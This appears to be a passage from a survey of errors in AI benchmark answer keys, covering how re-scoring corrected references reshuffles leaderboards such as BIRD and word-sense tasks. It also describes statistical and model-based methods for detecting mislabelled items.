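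### Knowledge graphs and long conversations

Zhang and colleagues checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 knowledge-graph datasets by hand and judged 57% of the answers correct on average. The rate was 52% for WebQSP and 49% for CWQ, the two datasets researchers use most, and ranged from 20% for MetaQA to 99% for FreeBaseQA, whose questions are very easy. It was 45% for Dynamic-KGQA, a dataset from 2025, so age can't be the only cause of bad answers. Most samples had only 60 questions, so the true rate behind a measured 45% could be anywhere from 33% to 57%. The 43% of answers not judged correct on average include wrong, incomplete and outdated ones.

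LoCoMo, a benchmark for systems that give language models a long-term memory, has better figures by question type. It contains 1,986 questions about ten long, artificial conversations. One category has 446 questions that the model should refuse to answer. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) found that 444 of them have an empty reference and that the scoring code rejects every output for those 444. Evaluations often leave this category out and use the other 1,540 questions.

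Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) lists 99 wrong reference answers (6.4%), including 24 that attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. One reference answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation has only "this beauty" and a photo caption about a red sports car. The car's name appears only in a search term that someone used to find the photo. *LazyMem* (2026) reports a similar rate, with 19 wrong reference answers among 314 questions.

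Other LoCoMo questions have no single right answer. One asks what personality traits Melanie might say Caroline has, and the reference is "Thoughtful, authentic, driven". *Mnemosyne* (2025), which presents a memory system, reviewed some of the system's rejected answers to such questions and considered many of them valid. The reviewers had built the system, so they had an interest in that result, and they looked only at rejected answers.

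*MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) regrades both accepted and rejected answers. GPT-5.5 first graded the outputs of four memory systems using only the reference. It then graded them again with the whole conversation available, after checking each reference without seeing the outputs. The table shows the share of answers accepted for Yadav's own system, MemStrata, and for a competitor, Letta.

| Question type | Questions | MemStrata, reference only | MemStrata, whole conversation | Letta, reference only | Letta, whole conversation |
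|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining several facts | 282 | 56.4% | 81.9% | 41.5% | 60.6% |
| Dates and times | 321 | 81.3% | 94.1% | 71.3% | 81.9% |
| Open-ended | 96 | 46.9% | 77.1% | 38.5% | 74.0% |
| Single facts | 841 | 88.0% | 94.3% | 75.7% | 80.9% |
| All | 1,540 | 78.2% | 90.9% | 66.2% | 76.9% |

Scores rose least on questions about single facts and most on open-ended questions, where incomplete references are most likely. Wrong references alone can't explain the increase, because GPT-5.5 reversed 211 rejections of MemStrata's answers, more than twice the number of errors Penfield Labs found. MemStrata's lead over Letta grew from 15 to 21 points on questions that combine several facts, but shrank from 8 to 3 on open-ended ones.

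Part of the increase may come from lenient grading, since Yadav admits that the judge passed several incomplete lists. No independent panel has checked the new grades. The second grading was stricter in one respect, because it rejected answers with unsupported details. A third system, Zep, lost credit on 108 answers for this or other reasons. In a sample of 30, the main answer was right in 27, but 25 added something the conversation didn't support, such as an exact date for "last week". Zep therefore gained only 3 points overall, while MemStrata gained 13.

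A more tolerant judge that still sees only the reference is a poor fix, because it can also accept wrong answers. Penfield Labs wrote vague wrong answers that mentioned the right topic but none of the details, and GPT-4o-mini, LoCoMo's usual judge, accepted 63% of them.

### One output scored against two references

Regrading changes both the reference and the judge. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) changed only the reference. They studied span labelling rather than question answering. Annotators marked every piece of personal data, such as a name or phone number, in customer-service texts, and the scorer required the exact start and end of each span. People can reasonably disagree about whether a name includes the title or a phone number includes the country code.

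Each of 2,628 prompts in six languages had two defensible references, one delivered by the annotation company and one by an expert who labelled the text again from scratch. The two references differed on 22.0% of the prompts, ranging from 17.3% in Portuguese to 29.9% in Arabic.

The scored outputs came from two human annotators, A and B, not from models. The measure was F1, which combines the share of an annotator's marked spans that are correct with the share of all correct spans that the annotator marked.

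| | Delivered reference | Expert reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 | 4.95 points |
| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 | 2.00 points |
| A's lead | 2.83 | −0.12 | 2.95 points |

A has a clear lead when scored against the delivered reference, but the lead disappears when scored against the expert's reference. The change in the lead is statistically significant (95% interval 1.97 to 3.87). In Hindi, A went from 4.0 points ahead to 1.3 points behind, although the 1.3-point deficit alone could be due to chance.

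The cause was an undocumented rule in the company's software, which kept A's version 98.7% of the time when A and B disagreed and nobody adjudicated. The delivered reference was therefore partly a copy of one of the outputs it was used to score. On the 135 prompts where the reference copied neither annotator, A scored 0.09 points lower than B, but the margin of error was about 4.5 points, so this result is inconclusive. The size of the shift is specific to this dataset and may not carry over to models. Still, a model that happened to mark names and numbers the way A does would have scored higher on this benchmark than an equally good one that followed B.

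## Re-scoring leaderboards after the answers are corrected

The customer-service texts allowed a comparison of only two annotators, but researchers have run the same kind of test on whole leaderboards. They keep the systems fixed, correct the references, and compare every system's score and rank before and after. On one leaderboard, the top two systems fell to seventh and eleventh place. On another, the only change in the ranking was a broken tie.

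### How a re-scoring works

The cleanest way to re-score a leaderboard is to score the same stored outputs against both the old and the corrected references, so that any change in the scores comes from the references. Two systems swap places when the correction raises the lower system's score by more than it raises the higher system's, and the difference exceeds the original gap between them.

Re-scoring old outputs works only if the questions stay the same. If a repair rewords a question, researchers have to run the systems again, because the old outputs answer the old wording. Language models often answer differently on a second run, so some of the change in scores may be unrelated to the correction.

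The usual summary of how far an order has changed is Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The formula treats every place alike, so with ten systems, swapping first and second place lowers ρ from 1 to 0.988, the same as swapping ninth and tenth.

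### Database queries

Text-to-SQL systems turn a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The reference answer is also a query, and the scorer runs both and compares the results. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited two such benchmarks, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow, in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*.

One BIRD question asks what percentage of playing cards without a power value are in French. The reference query links each card to a table with one row per translation, so it counts a card once for every language and returns 13.0%. Counting each card once gives 48.0%.

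An AI agent based on OpenAI's o3 looked for such errors by running test queries against the databases, and wrote a report on each question. Two of the researchers independently checked every error it reported. The team then looked for similar errors in other questions and added the errors found by an earlier audit. They found defects in 263 of the 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries (62.8%). The earlier audit had found defects in 32.3% of the BIRD Mini-Dev questions.

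In both benchmarks, about 58% of the defective questions had a query that misread the structure or contents of the database. About 30% of BIRD's defective questions were ambiguous, so a stricter definition of a defect would give a lower rate. The reviewers also read the agent's reasons before deciding, which may have anchored their judgments and raised the count. But they did not recheck every question the agent had passed, so they may have missed some defects.

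To measure the effect on the leaderboard, Jin and colleagues randomly sampled 100 questions from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed the reference query in 41 cases, the wording of the question in 19 and the background notes supplied with it in 17. For six questions, they also added records to the database so that a faulty query could no longer return the right result by luck. They then ran 16 open-source agents on both the original and corrected versions.

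On average, an agent went from wrong to right on 16.4 questions and from right to wrong on 8. The agents' scores changed by between −7% and +31% relative to their original values, and some agents moved nine places in the ranking. The table gives scores and ranks for seven of the agents. The last column comes from a version in which people corrected only the reference queries, not the questions.

| Agent | Original | Fully corrected | Only queries corrected |
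|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1st) | 71% (7th) | 69% (13th) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2nd) | 69% (11th) | 71% (7th) |
| GSR | 66% (4th) | 68% (13th) | 75% (3rd) |
| GenaSQL | 64% (6th) | 81% (1st) | 75% (3rd) |
| CHESS | 62% (7th) | 81% (1st) | 80% (1st) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14th) | 75% (5th) | 70% (10th) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% (15th) | 52% (16th) | 58% (15th) |

CHESS had been marked wrong on many questions it answered correctly. On 12 questions, its result changed from wrong to right when only the reference query changed, and on 11 of those its original query matched the new reference. In five of the 12, the annotators had left out DISTINCT, the keyword that stops a database from counting the same thing twice. SFT CodeS-15B had also left it out on two of those five questions, so its answers to those two were marked wrong after the correction.

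Agents may repeat annotators' mistakes because they have learned from similar examples. The four agents built on models fine-tuned for this kind of task gained 2 points on average, and the other twelve gained 10. But some of the new references may also reflect how OpenAI's models interpret questions. The auditing agent, which was based on an OpenAI model, proposed many of the new queries, and the team revised questions until they and the agent agreed. The ten agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o gained 11 points on average, compared with 3 for the other six. None of the fine-tuned agents used GPT-4o, so these results can't separate the two explanations.

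### How much 100 questions and 16 agents can show

The ranks before and after the full correction have a correlation of 0.32 (p = 0.23). With 16 agents, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so the two orders may be unrelated, or the old leaderboard may have been a fairly good guide to the new order.

Jin and colleagues also compared the agents' ranks on the 100 uncorrected questions with their ranks on the full development set, and found a correlation of 0.85. The sample preserved most of the leaderboard's order, so a poor choice of questions can't explain the drop to 0.32.

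Ranks exaggerate small differences when scores are close. On the original questions, nine agents scored between 58% and 64%, so six questions separated sixth place from fourteenth. After the correction, eight agents scored between 68% and 71%. One agent, GSR, fell from fourth to thirteenth although its score rose by two points. Three more correct answers would have tied it for seventh. When people corrected only the queries, GSR came third.

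The rise of CHESS is better supported. It came first, or tied for first, in all four corrected versions that Jin and colleagues tried. It went from 11 points behind Contextual-SQL to 10 points ahead, a swing nearly three times its standard error. The new lead is less certain than the swing, because by McNemar's test a lead of 10 questions is significant only if the two agents' results differ on 26 questions or fewer.

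Running the agents again also added some noise. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%. On the corrected questions it gained 26 marks and lost 4, which alone would have raised its score to 84%. The three-point difference presumably came from uncorrected questions. Jin and colleagues report no second run on the original questions, which would have measured this variation.

The ranking also depends on what is corrected. On the same 100 questions, the ranking after full correction has a correlation of only 0.59 with the ranking after people corrected the queries alone, though both sets of repairs were careful. The study is good evidence that the old order was unreliable and that CHESS should have ranked higher, but it doesn't establish the right order for the agents in the middle.

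### Word senses and three close leaders

A much lower defect rate can determine which system ranks first if the top scores are close. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) examines a task in which a system chooses the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", for example, "study" could mean an investigation or the document that reports it. The next sentence mentions "the report", so the document sense is correct.

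Researchers scored the stored predictions of 11 systems on 4,861 items against three sets of labels: the standard set from 2017, a correction from 2022, and their own further correction, lexEN. To make lexEN, they ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 and flagged 363 items on which at least six disagreed with the 2022 label. Three lexicographers then judged each flagged item independently, and a sense needed two votes to be accepted. This changed 211 labels, or 4.3% of the final set, and removed 56 items.

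| System | 2017 labels | 2022 labels | lexEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |

SANDWiCH, a specialised system, ranks first on the 2017 labels but sixth of the 11 systems on lexEN. Most of the other systems moved only a place or two, so the rank correlation between the two orders is still 0.82. The leader can therefore change even when the rank correlation is high.

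The new labels don't establish a winner among the top three either. GPT-5.5 leads Claude Fable 5 by 19 items (p = 0.20) and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 33 (p = 0.03, which is not significant after correcting for three comparisons).

Philippov and colleagues also counted the answers that changed from wrong to right, and from right to wrong, when scored against lexEN instead of the 2022 labels. GPT-5.5 gained credit on 190 items and lost it on 5. Claude Fable 5 gained 177 and lost 17, while ConSeC, another specialised system, gained 113 and lost 79. A system loses credit only where it had given the old, wrong sense, so the losses directly measure the wrong-reference match rate. On the 211 changed labels, that rate was 2% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude Fable 5 and 37% for ConSeC.

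These counts are also a rough test of memorisation, since a model that had memorised the 2022 labels would have lost credit on many of the corrected items. GPT-5.5's five losses are weak evidence against memorisation, because lexicographers saw an item only if most of the GPT-5.5 variants had rejected its label. Claude Fable 5 is a better test because it came out after the items were flagged, and it too shows little sign of having memorised the old labels.

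However, the flagging method favours language models over specialised systems. If GPT-5.5 gave the same wrong answer as the label, no lexicographer reviewed the item, and a specialised system that chose the right sense still gets no credit. Philippov and colleagues checked the 4,554 unreviewed items with five model families that were not used for flagging. All five differed from the label on only 16 items. This suggests that few such errors were missed, but these were also language models and may share GPT-5.5's mistakes.

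Specialised systems may match so many wrong labels because they are trained on SemCor, an older collection of text labelled from the same dictionary. Philippov and colleagues had language models relabel SemCor, then retrained three specialised systems on it without changing anything else. Accuracy rose by several points on test sets whose labels they had not changed. Faulty training labels had therefore been lowering the systems' accuracy, which makes it more plausible that the systems had also learned some of the same mistakes that appear in the test labels.

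### Medical questions, where the order held

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compared twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets. Claude Opus 5.5 then audited the answer keys of 612 questions without seeing the models' answers, and flagged 136. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined every flag and upheld 125.

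Sixty of the 125 flagged questions came from the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 65 came from the 107 that all twelve models had missed. The audit found no defects in a random sample of 60 questions that every model had solved. Of the 125 flagged questions, only 22 had keys that were outright wrong, 3 had outdated keys, 37 had an equally good alternative answer, and 63 were ambiguous or flawed in some other way. No clinician checked whether the questions were flagged correctly.

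Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had been tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro, moved ahead of it.

The ranking was stable partly because all twelve models had scored zero on 65 of the removed questions. Removing those raised every score by the same proportion, so it could not affect the order. Only the other 60 removed questions, 2% of the total, could have changed it.

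Correcting the 65 keys might have had a different result from deleting the questions, because only models that had given the corrected answer would gain a mark. On 45 of the questions that every model missed, the auditor's reviewer chose the same answer as most of the models. The top two models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, are only 14 questions apart, so new keys could swap them even though deletion did not. Nananukul and Kejriwal's statement that questions missed by every model "cannot change the ranking" is true only if the keys stay as they are or the questions are deleted.

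The audit also left out about a third of the questions, those on which the four leaders agreed but the twelve models were neither all marked right nor all marked wrong. If the key to one of these questions was wrong and the leaders answered correctly, a weaker model that matched the key kept credit for a wrong answer.

### What predicts a reshuffle

| Leaderboard | Questions changed or removed | Scores before | Change in score | Effect on the order |
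|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, 100 questions | 48% | 56% to 73% | −4 to +19 points | New leader, rank correlation 0.32 |
| Word senses, 2022 labels to lexEN | 4.3% | 61% to 92% | −0.9 to +3.8 points | First and third swapped |
| Four medical benchmarks | 4.1% | 65% to 88% | +2 to +3 points | One tie broken |

The defect rate limits how far scores can move, but it poorly predicts whether the ranking will change. The word-sense and medical corrections affected almost the same share of questions, but only one of them produced a new leader. HLE-Verified changed about a quarter of Humanity's Last Exam, yet the ranking of seven models stayed almost the same because all of them gained by similar amounts.

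A better guide to whether rankings will change is how much the gains vary compared with the gaps between systems, as the condition for a reversal implies. On BIRD, the gains varied by 23 points and the original scores by only 17, so a large reshuffle was likely. On the medical benchmarks, the gains varied by about one point and the original scores by 23. Among the three leading word-sense models, the gains also varied by one point, but the original scores were only 0.3 points apart. Rankings were also at risk in the re-grading of MedCalc-Bench, where the four models' gains varied by as much as their original scores.

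Nobody knows how much each system's score will change until the references are corrected, but the types of system on a leaderboard give some indication. In the three cases here, which are too few to establish a rule, gains were most uneven where systems trained on labels similar to the benchmark's competed with general-purpose models. Rankings of similar general-purpose models will probably change less, except where a fraction of a point separates the scores.

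### Deleting, relabelling, accepting more answers and rewriting

The effect on a ranking also depends on how the benchmark's maintainers repair the defects. In the earlier invented benchmark about visitor attractions, for example, 20 of the 50 latest-entry questions wrongly had the closing time as their reference answer. Model A answered 18 of those 20 correctly, Model B gave the closing time on 12 of them, and the two did equally well on the other 30.

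| What the maintainers do with the 20 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 78% |
| Delete them | 90% | 90% |
| Replace the wrong references | 90% | 70% |
| Accept both the old and the new answer | 90% | 94% |

Replacing the references is the only method that gives the true scores. Deleting the affected questions removes exactly the ones that test whether a model can apply a last-entry rule, so A's advantage disappears. Accepting both answers gives B credit for its mistakes and puts it ahead.

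Deletion is still popular because an auditor only has to establish that a question is defective, without finding the right answer, and researchers can reuse the stored outputs. But the remaining questions may differ in subject and difficulty from the original set. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, tested whether deletion affects rankings more than chance would. They used language models to check twelve multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules that teachers follow when writing exams, such as avoiding ambiguous wording and making the wrong options plausible. A question can break one of these rules and still have a correct reference answer, as many of the flagged questions do.

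Deleting every question that broke two or more rules moved some of the ten tested models by up to two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. The rank correlation with the full set was 0.927, compared with 0.986 after deleting the same number of questions at random, a statistically significant difference. Deleting questions that were available online, or that models could guess from the options alone, left the order unchanged.

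GPT-5 scored 87.8% on the full set, 95.8% after the flagged questions were removed, and 91.6% after random deletion. Deleting questions at random from a single pool should leave the score about the same, so the random deletions probably removed as many questions from each benchmark as the flags did. HellaSwag, for example, disappeared entirely because every one of its questions broke at least two rules. If this explanation is right, nearly half of GPT-5's gain came from the change in the mix of benchmarks rather than from removing badly written questions.

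The method may also partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro is the new leader. Balepur and colleagues chose the best judge for each rule, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people better than any other model overall, so it probably judged many of the rules. A model that helps decide which questions are unclear may remove the ones it has trouble answering.

In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, Moore and Diana (2026) make the related point that the random deletions account for chance in which questions remain, but don't measure the effect that correcting the questions would have had. Moore also helped develop BenchMarker.

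Relabelling keeps the questions and the stored outputs, so it comes closest to changing only the references. But somebody has to know the right answer, and whoever proposes it can favour some systems, as GPT-5.5 may have done in the word-sense study. Relabelling also can't repair a question that has several good answers or is missing information, such as the MMLU questions that MMLU-Redux records as having no clear answer.

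When a question has several good answers, the natural remedy is to accept all of them, provided that each is correct. Philippov and colleagues tried something similar by merging dictionary senses that are hard to tell apart. On the items that reached the lexicographers, the three reviewers had agreed only moderately (multi-rater kappa of 0.54). With merged senses, the scores were fairer, but the top three models all scored between 98.6% and 98.7% and could no longer be separated.

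Only rewriting can fix a question with missing information. It also takes the most work, because researchers have to run every system again, and it often introduces new defects. The Spider 2.0-Snow team reworded 71 of the 121 public questions to remove ambiguities. According to Jin and colleagues, this lowered the defect rate only from 66.1% to 62.8% and added new errors to six questions. One question about motorcycle accidents now defines a percentage of deaths as deaths divided by collisions, which can exceed 100% if several people die in each collision.

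Language models are not yet reliable at repairing benchmark questions either. Balepur and colleagues gave three models a list of the faults in each of a set of questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and asked them to fix the questions. The share of questions that broke two or more rules fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but between 56% and 68% of the rewritten questions had a new fault. Language models also introduced errors into MMLU-Pro, where they were used to write additional wrong options for MMLU questions. By BenchMarker's count, the share of questions in which a supposedly wrong option is correct rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how much an element's atomic number changes. The reference answer is "zero", and one of the added options is "does not change".

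Even a successful repair can change what a question tests. Moore and Diana describe a pilot study in which software and GPT-4o revised 20 economics questions. Experts found no writing faults in 17 of the revised questions, but only 14 still tested what the author had intended. For benchmarks, Moore and Diana recommend pairing each original question with its repaired version, covering the same topics, and rerunning every model.

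## Finding defects from the models' own answers

Expert review is slow, but anyone who has run a benchmark on several models can find evidence of defects more quickly in the models' answers. In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, Sasha scores 14 points in a basketball game and Julie scores 4 fewer. In the next game, Sasha scores 6 fewer than Julie did in the first. Julie scored 10, so Sasha's second score is 4 and her total for both games is 18, but the reference answer is 14.

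Weak models will sometimes answer 14 by mistake, while strong models will nearly always answer 18. Better models therefore match the key less often, whereas on a sound question they match it more often. The strong models' agreement on 18 is also evidence that the key is wrong. If they had given many different answers, the question would more likely be hard or unclear.

Benchmarks made of questions that models fail collect wrong keys for the same reason. Guo compared the ImageNet photographs that all 66 classifiers got wrong with an equal number chosen by a common method for finding label errors, which picks the photographs where the classifiers had the lowest average confidence in the label. Labels were wrong for 61% of the photographs that every classifier failed and 58% of the low-confidence ones, and the two sets shared 77% of their photographs. A benchmark builder who keeps only the questions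 that models fail is therefore selecting them much as a search for label errors would, but leaving the errors in the published benchmark.

### Counting the models that disagree

The simplest method is to count the models whose answers differ from the answer key. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks totaling 48,662 questions. They flagged 1,140 questions where at least half of the models with a readable answer chose the same answer and it differed from the key. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these, using web search restricted to authoritative sources such as vulnerability databases.

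GPT-5.4 confirmed 238 keys as mislabelled (23.8%) and found 653 correct (65.4%). In 16 cases both the key and the models' answer were wrong, and 91 remained uncertain. One mislabelled question asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The answer is 52 bytes, but the key gives 60. Two people checked 50 of GPT-5.4's verdicts and agreed with 46, so its errors probably don't explain the high rate of false alarms.

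Models often make the same mistake on a hard question. AthenaBench accounts for 795 of the 1,140 flags, and more than 95% of its questions require analysis rather than recall. Many of its questions ask the model to rate the severity of a software flaw from a short description, and models may easily misjudge the same component of the rating.

Flag precision, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on how common wrong keys are, so the precision measured on one benchmark is a poor guide to the precision on another. Suppose a rule flags 80% of the wrong keys in a benchmark and 4% of the correct ones. If 5% of 1,000 keys are wrong, it flags 40 wrong keys and 38 correct ones, so its precision is 51%. With 1% wrong keys, the precision of the same rule is 17%, and with 20% it is 83%.

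The audit covered only flagged questions, so 23.8% is not the defect rate for the whole benchmark. GPT-5.4 rejected 254 keys, or 0.5% of all the questions, and this is a minimum because nobody checked the unflagged ones.

### Giving more weight to stronger models

A count treats a weak model's disagreement like a strong model's. Item response theory, which exam designers use to analyse test questions, takes ability into account. Land and Bikel used its four-parameter version, in which the chance that a model matches the key is

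P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The other letters have new meanings in this formula:

- θ is the model's ability, estimated from its answers to many items.
- b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two limits.
- a is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance changes with ability around that point.
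- c is the limit for very weak models, which is about 0.25 if they guess among four options.
- d is the limit for very strong models. It should be close to 1 on a sound item and close to 0 on an item with a wrong key.

The table gives the chance of matching the key on a four-option item with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25.

| Model's ability | Upper limit d = 1 | Upper limit d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (weak) | 26.3% | 24.6% |
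| 0 (average) | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 (strong) | 98.7% | 0.4% |

Suppose the weak model matches the key and the other two do not. With d = 1, the chance of that pattern is 0.263 × 0.375 × 0.013, or about 0.13%. With d = 0, it is about 21%, about 160 times higher, so the key is probably wrong.

Land and Bikel made this comparison for every item. They first estimated the models' abilities from items on which the better models did better. Then, with the abilities fixed, they fitted each item's a, b and c twice, once with d forced to 1 and once with d forced to 0. Their indicator is the average log-likelihood per model with d = 0 minus the average with d = 1, and a positive value flags the item. Estimating d directly makes it hard to rank items by how suspect they are, because most estimates came out almost exactly 1. The direct fit can also settle on a poor solution, as when it gave one mislabelled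 item an upper limit of 0.73.

They applied the method to the answers of 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better of several replies, and the other three have factual multiple-choice questions. The method flagged 874 items. Precision was 98% among the 100 most suspicious items and 95% among the top 200.

The labels used to check the flags came from GPT-5.4, which read strong models' arguments on both sides before deciding. The method flags items on which strong models reject the key, so a mistake that strong models share could produce both a flag and its confirmation. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but the other strong models may share its mistakes. Land and Bikel also excluded items that GPT-5.4 considered a matter of taste when they calculated the 95%. If those items count as defects, 81%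 of all 874 flags were justified.

GPT-5.4 also found fault with 3% of the unflagged items, or roughly 550, compared with about 710 of the flagged items. The method therefore missed over 40% of the items that GPT-5.4 considered faulty.

A much simpler rule, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models answer differently from the key, does nearly as well at the top of the list. Its precision in the top 200 was 91.5%, compared with 73.5% when all the models were counted. Most of the improvement comes from counting only the strongest models, which a team without a statistician could do in a spreadsheet.

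The fitted method also needs many models. Its precision in the top 100 fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with 7.

Some correctly keyed questions look just like miskeyed ones. If a question has a tempting wrong option, weak models may guess at random while strong models agree on it. Land and Bikel think this happened on six flagged questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked. They treated its keys as correct because non-experts can't judge them, so some of the six keys could be wrong.

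The method compares weak and strong models, so Land and Bikel had to exclude items on which all the generative models gave the same answer. This exclusion removes the items with the strongest evidence of a defect, those where the shared answer differs from the key. Land and Bikel read all 27 of these and found 22 wrong labels and 5 matters of taste. Anyone using the method should review such items separately.

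### Correlations between questions

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) starts from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that average holds all the information the answers give about a model's ability, the chance of a correct answer must follow the Rasch model, σ(θ − b), where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Better models then have a higher chance on every question, so success on any two questions should be positively correlated across models. A question with a wrong key tends to break this pattern, because the models that give the keyed answer do worse on other questions.

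Truong and colleagues mainly use a question's average tetrachoric correlation with all the others, which treats each right or wrong answer as showing whether a continuous level of performance passed a threshold. For each of nine benchmarks, they sent the 50 most suspicious questions to reviewers. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed those from MedQA and from two medical subjects in MMLU. Many of the flagged MedQA questions lacked clinical context or referred to a missing figure, and some had options too similar to tell apart. This fits the physician audits of MedQA.

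Reviewers confirmed 84% of the flags on the benchmark with the best result of the nine, but that figure includes faults in the scorer. On GSM8K, for example, the scorer accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". When people inspected the first 100 questions of that benchmark, they judged about 30 invalid. About 28 of those had scoring problems, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. High flag precision on such data may therefore be weak evidence of errors in the answer key.

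A negative correlation can also occur when a question is sound. If a benchmark mixes unrelated skills, a question about one may correlate negatively with questions about the others. In one flagged item from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, the prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds got better marks.

Truong and colleagues recommend using answers from 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes, so including more of that company's models adds little new evidence.

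### When models have learned the wrong labels

Confident learning, the method behind Northcutt and colleagues' search for label errors, uses a single model's probabilities. A classifier trained on the labels assigns a probability to every category for examples it did not train on. The threshold for each category is the average probability that the classifier gives to that category across the examples labelled with it. If the threshold for "memo" is 0.90 and a page labelled "letter" gets a probability of 0.93 for "memo", the method counts the page as a likely memo. Adding up such cases gives an estimate of the error rate.

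*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) compared this estimate with a complete human review. RVL-CDIP has 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and forms. Seven student volunteers inspected every page over about two years, and the project lead rechecked all the pages they rejected or were unsure about. The review found that 11.8% of the labels in the 40,000-page test set were wrong or uncertain. Confident learning with eleven classifiers gave estimates between 2.0% and 6.0%.

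The method flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels, and 40% to 57% of its flags were correct. Some of the 11.8% are pages that fit no category or more than one, which a classifier could hardly be expected to sort out. But the method did little better on pages with a clear correct category, where it found 11% to 26% of the bad labels.

The classifiers had learned the labelling errors. Of the pages labelled "letter" that reviewers moved to another category, 84% were memos, so a model trained on the original labels learns to label many memos as letters. Nearly a third of the test pages labelled "letter" had bad labels, and the flags caught 12% of those. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate classifier on the original labels, found the fewest errors.

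Language models usually don't train on a benchmark's labels, so they should detect more of its errors than these classifiers did. That advantage disappears if the benchmark's answers were in their training data, or if the models learned from the same mistaken sources as the people who wrote the answer key.

### How strict the auditor is

Because most flags need checking, researchers increasingly have another model check them. The number of confirmed errors then depends heavily on which model they choose. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited the test set of HH-RLHF, 8,552 pairs of chatbot replies with a human label for the better reply in each pair. They flagged 450 pairs where a model's confidence in the human label changed unusually strongly after it was shown similar examples. They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each flagged pair with the similar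 pair that contradicted it most.

Gemini confirmed 191 label errors. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same material, at least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38. Requiring all three to agree therefore reduces the count to about a fifth of Gemini's. According to Song and colleagues, the models differ mainly in how sure they must be before they call a label wrong.

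Gemini marked 31.5% of the flagged labels as wrong, but also 18.4% of randomly chosen ones. At that second rate, the whole test set would contain nearly 1,600 errors, about eight times the number in the audit. Either the labels are very poor or Gemini rejects too many correct ones. A human review of a few hundred random pairs would help determine which, though people also disagree about which of two replies is better.

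*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, describes a cautious version of the same approach. Three model judges audited 15 sets of Arabic test questions, and the Jais Team deleted a question only if all three found it faulty. This removed 5.3% of the questions, including one whose key gives NATO 15 members instead of 32. A faulty question stayed in if even one judge missed the defect, so 5.3% probably underestimates the defect rate.

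### Correcting the count

A count of flags can still yield a defect rate if the auditor's own error rates are known. If a model flags a share F of all items, a fraction P of its flags are right (precision), and it catches a fraction R of all the defects (recall), then

defect rate = F × P / R

Multiplying the flagged share F by the precision P gives the share of items that are both flagged and defective, and dividing by the recall R adds the defective items that the model missed. On RVL-CDIP, LayoutLMv3's classifier flagged 2.2% of the pages with a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 10.5%. The formula gives a defect rate of 12.0%, which has to match the human review, apart from rounding, because P and R came from that review. The formula is useful when someone measures P and R on a sample and applies them to the rest of the benchmark.

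Guo measured the precision and recall of two model judges on photographs that people had already relabelled. This check was necessary because in ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the judges found 4.0% of the labels wrong, while a person who had not seen the labels found 10%.

People also miss errors. In the part of ImageNet-Hard that did not come from ImageNet, the same person found 41% of the labels wrong, and Guo raised this to 57% to allow for missed errors. If the person flagged no correct labels as wrong, Guo's correction implies that they found 72% of the wrong labels.

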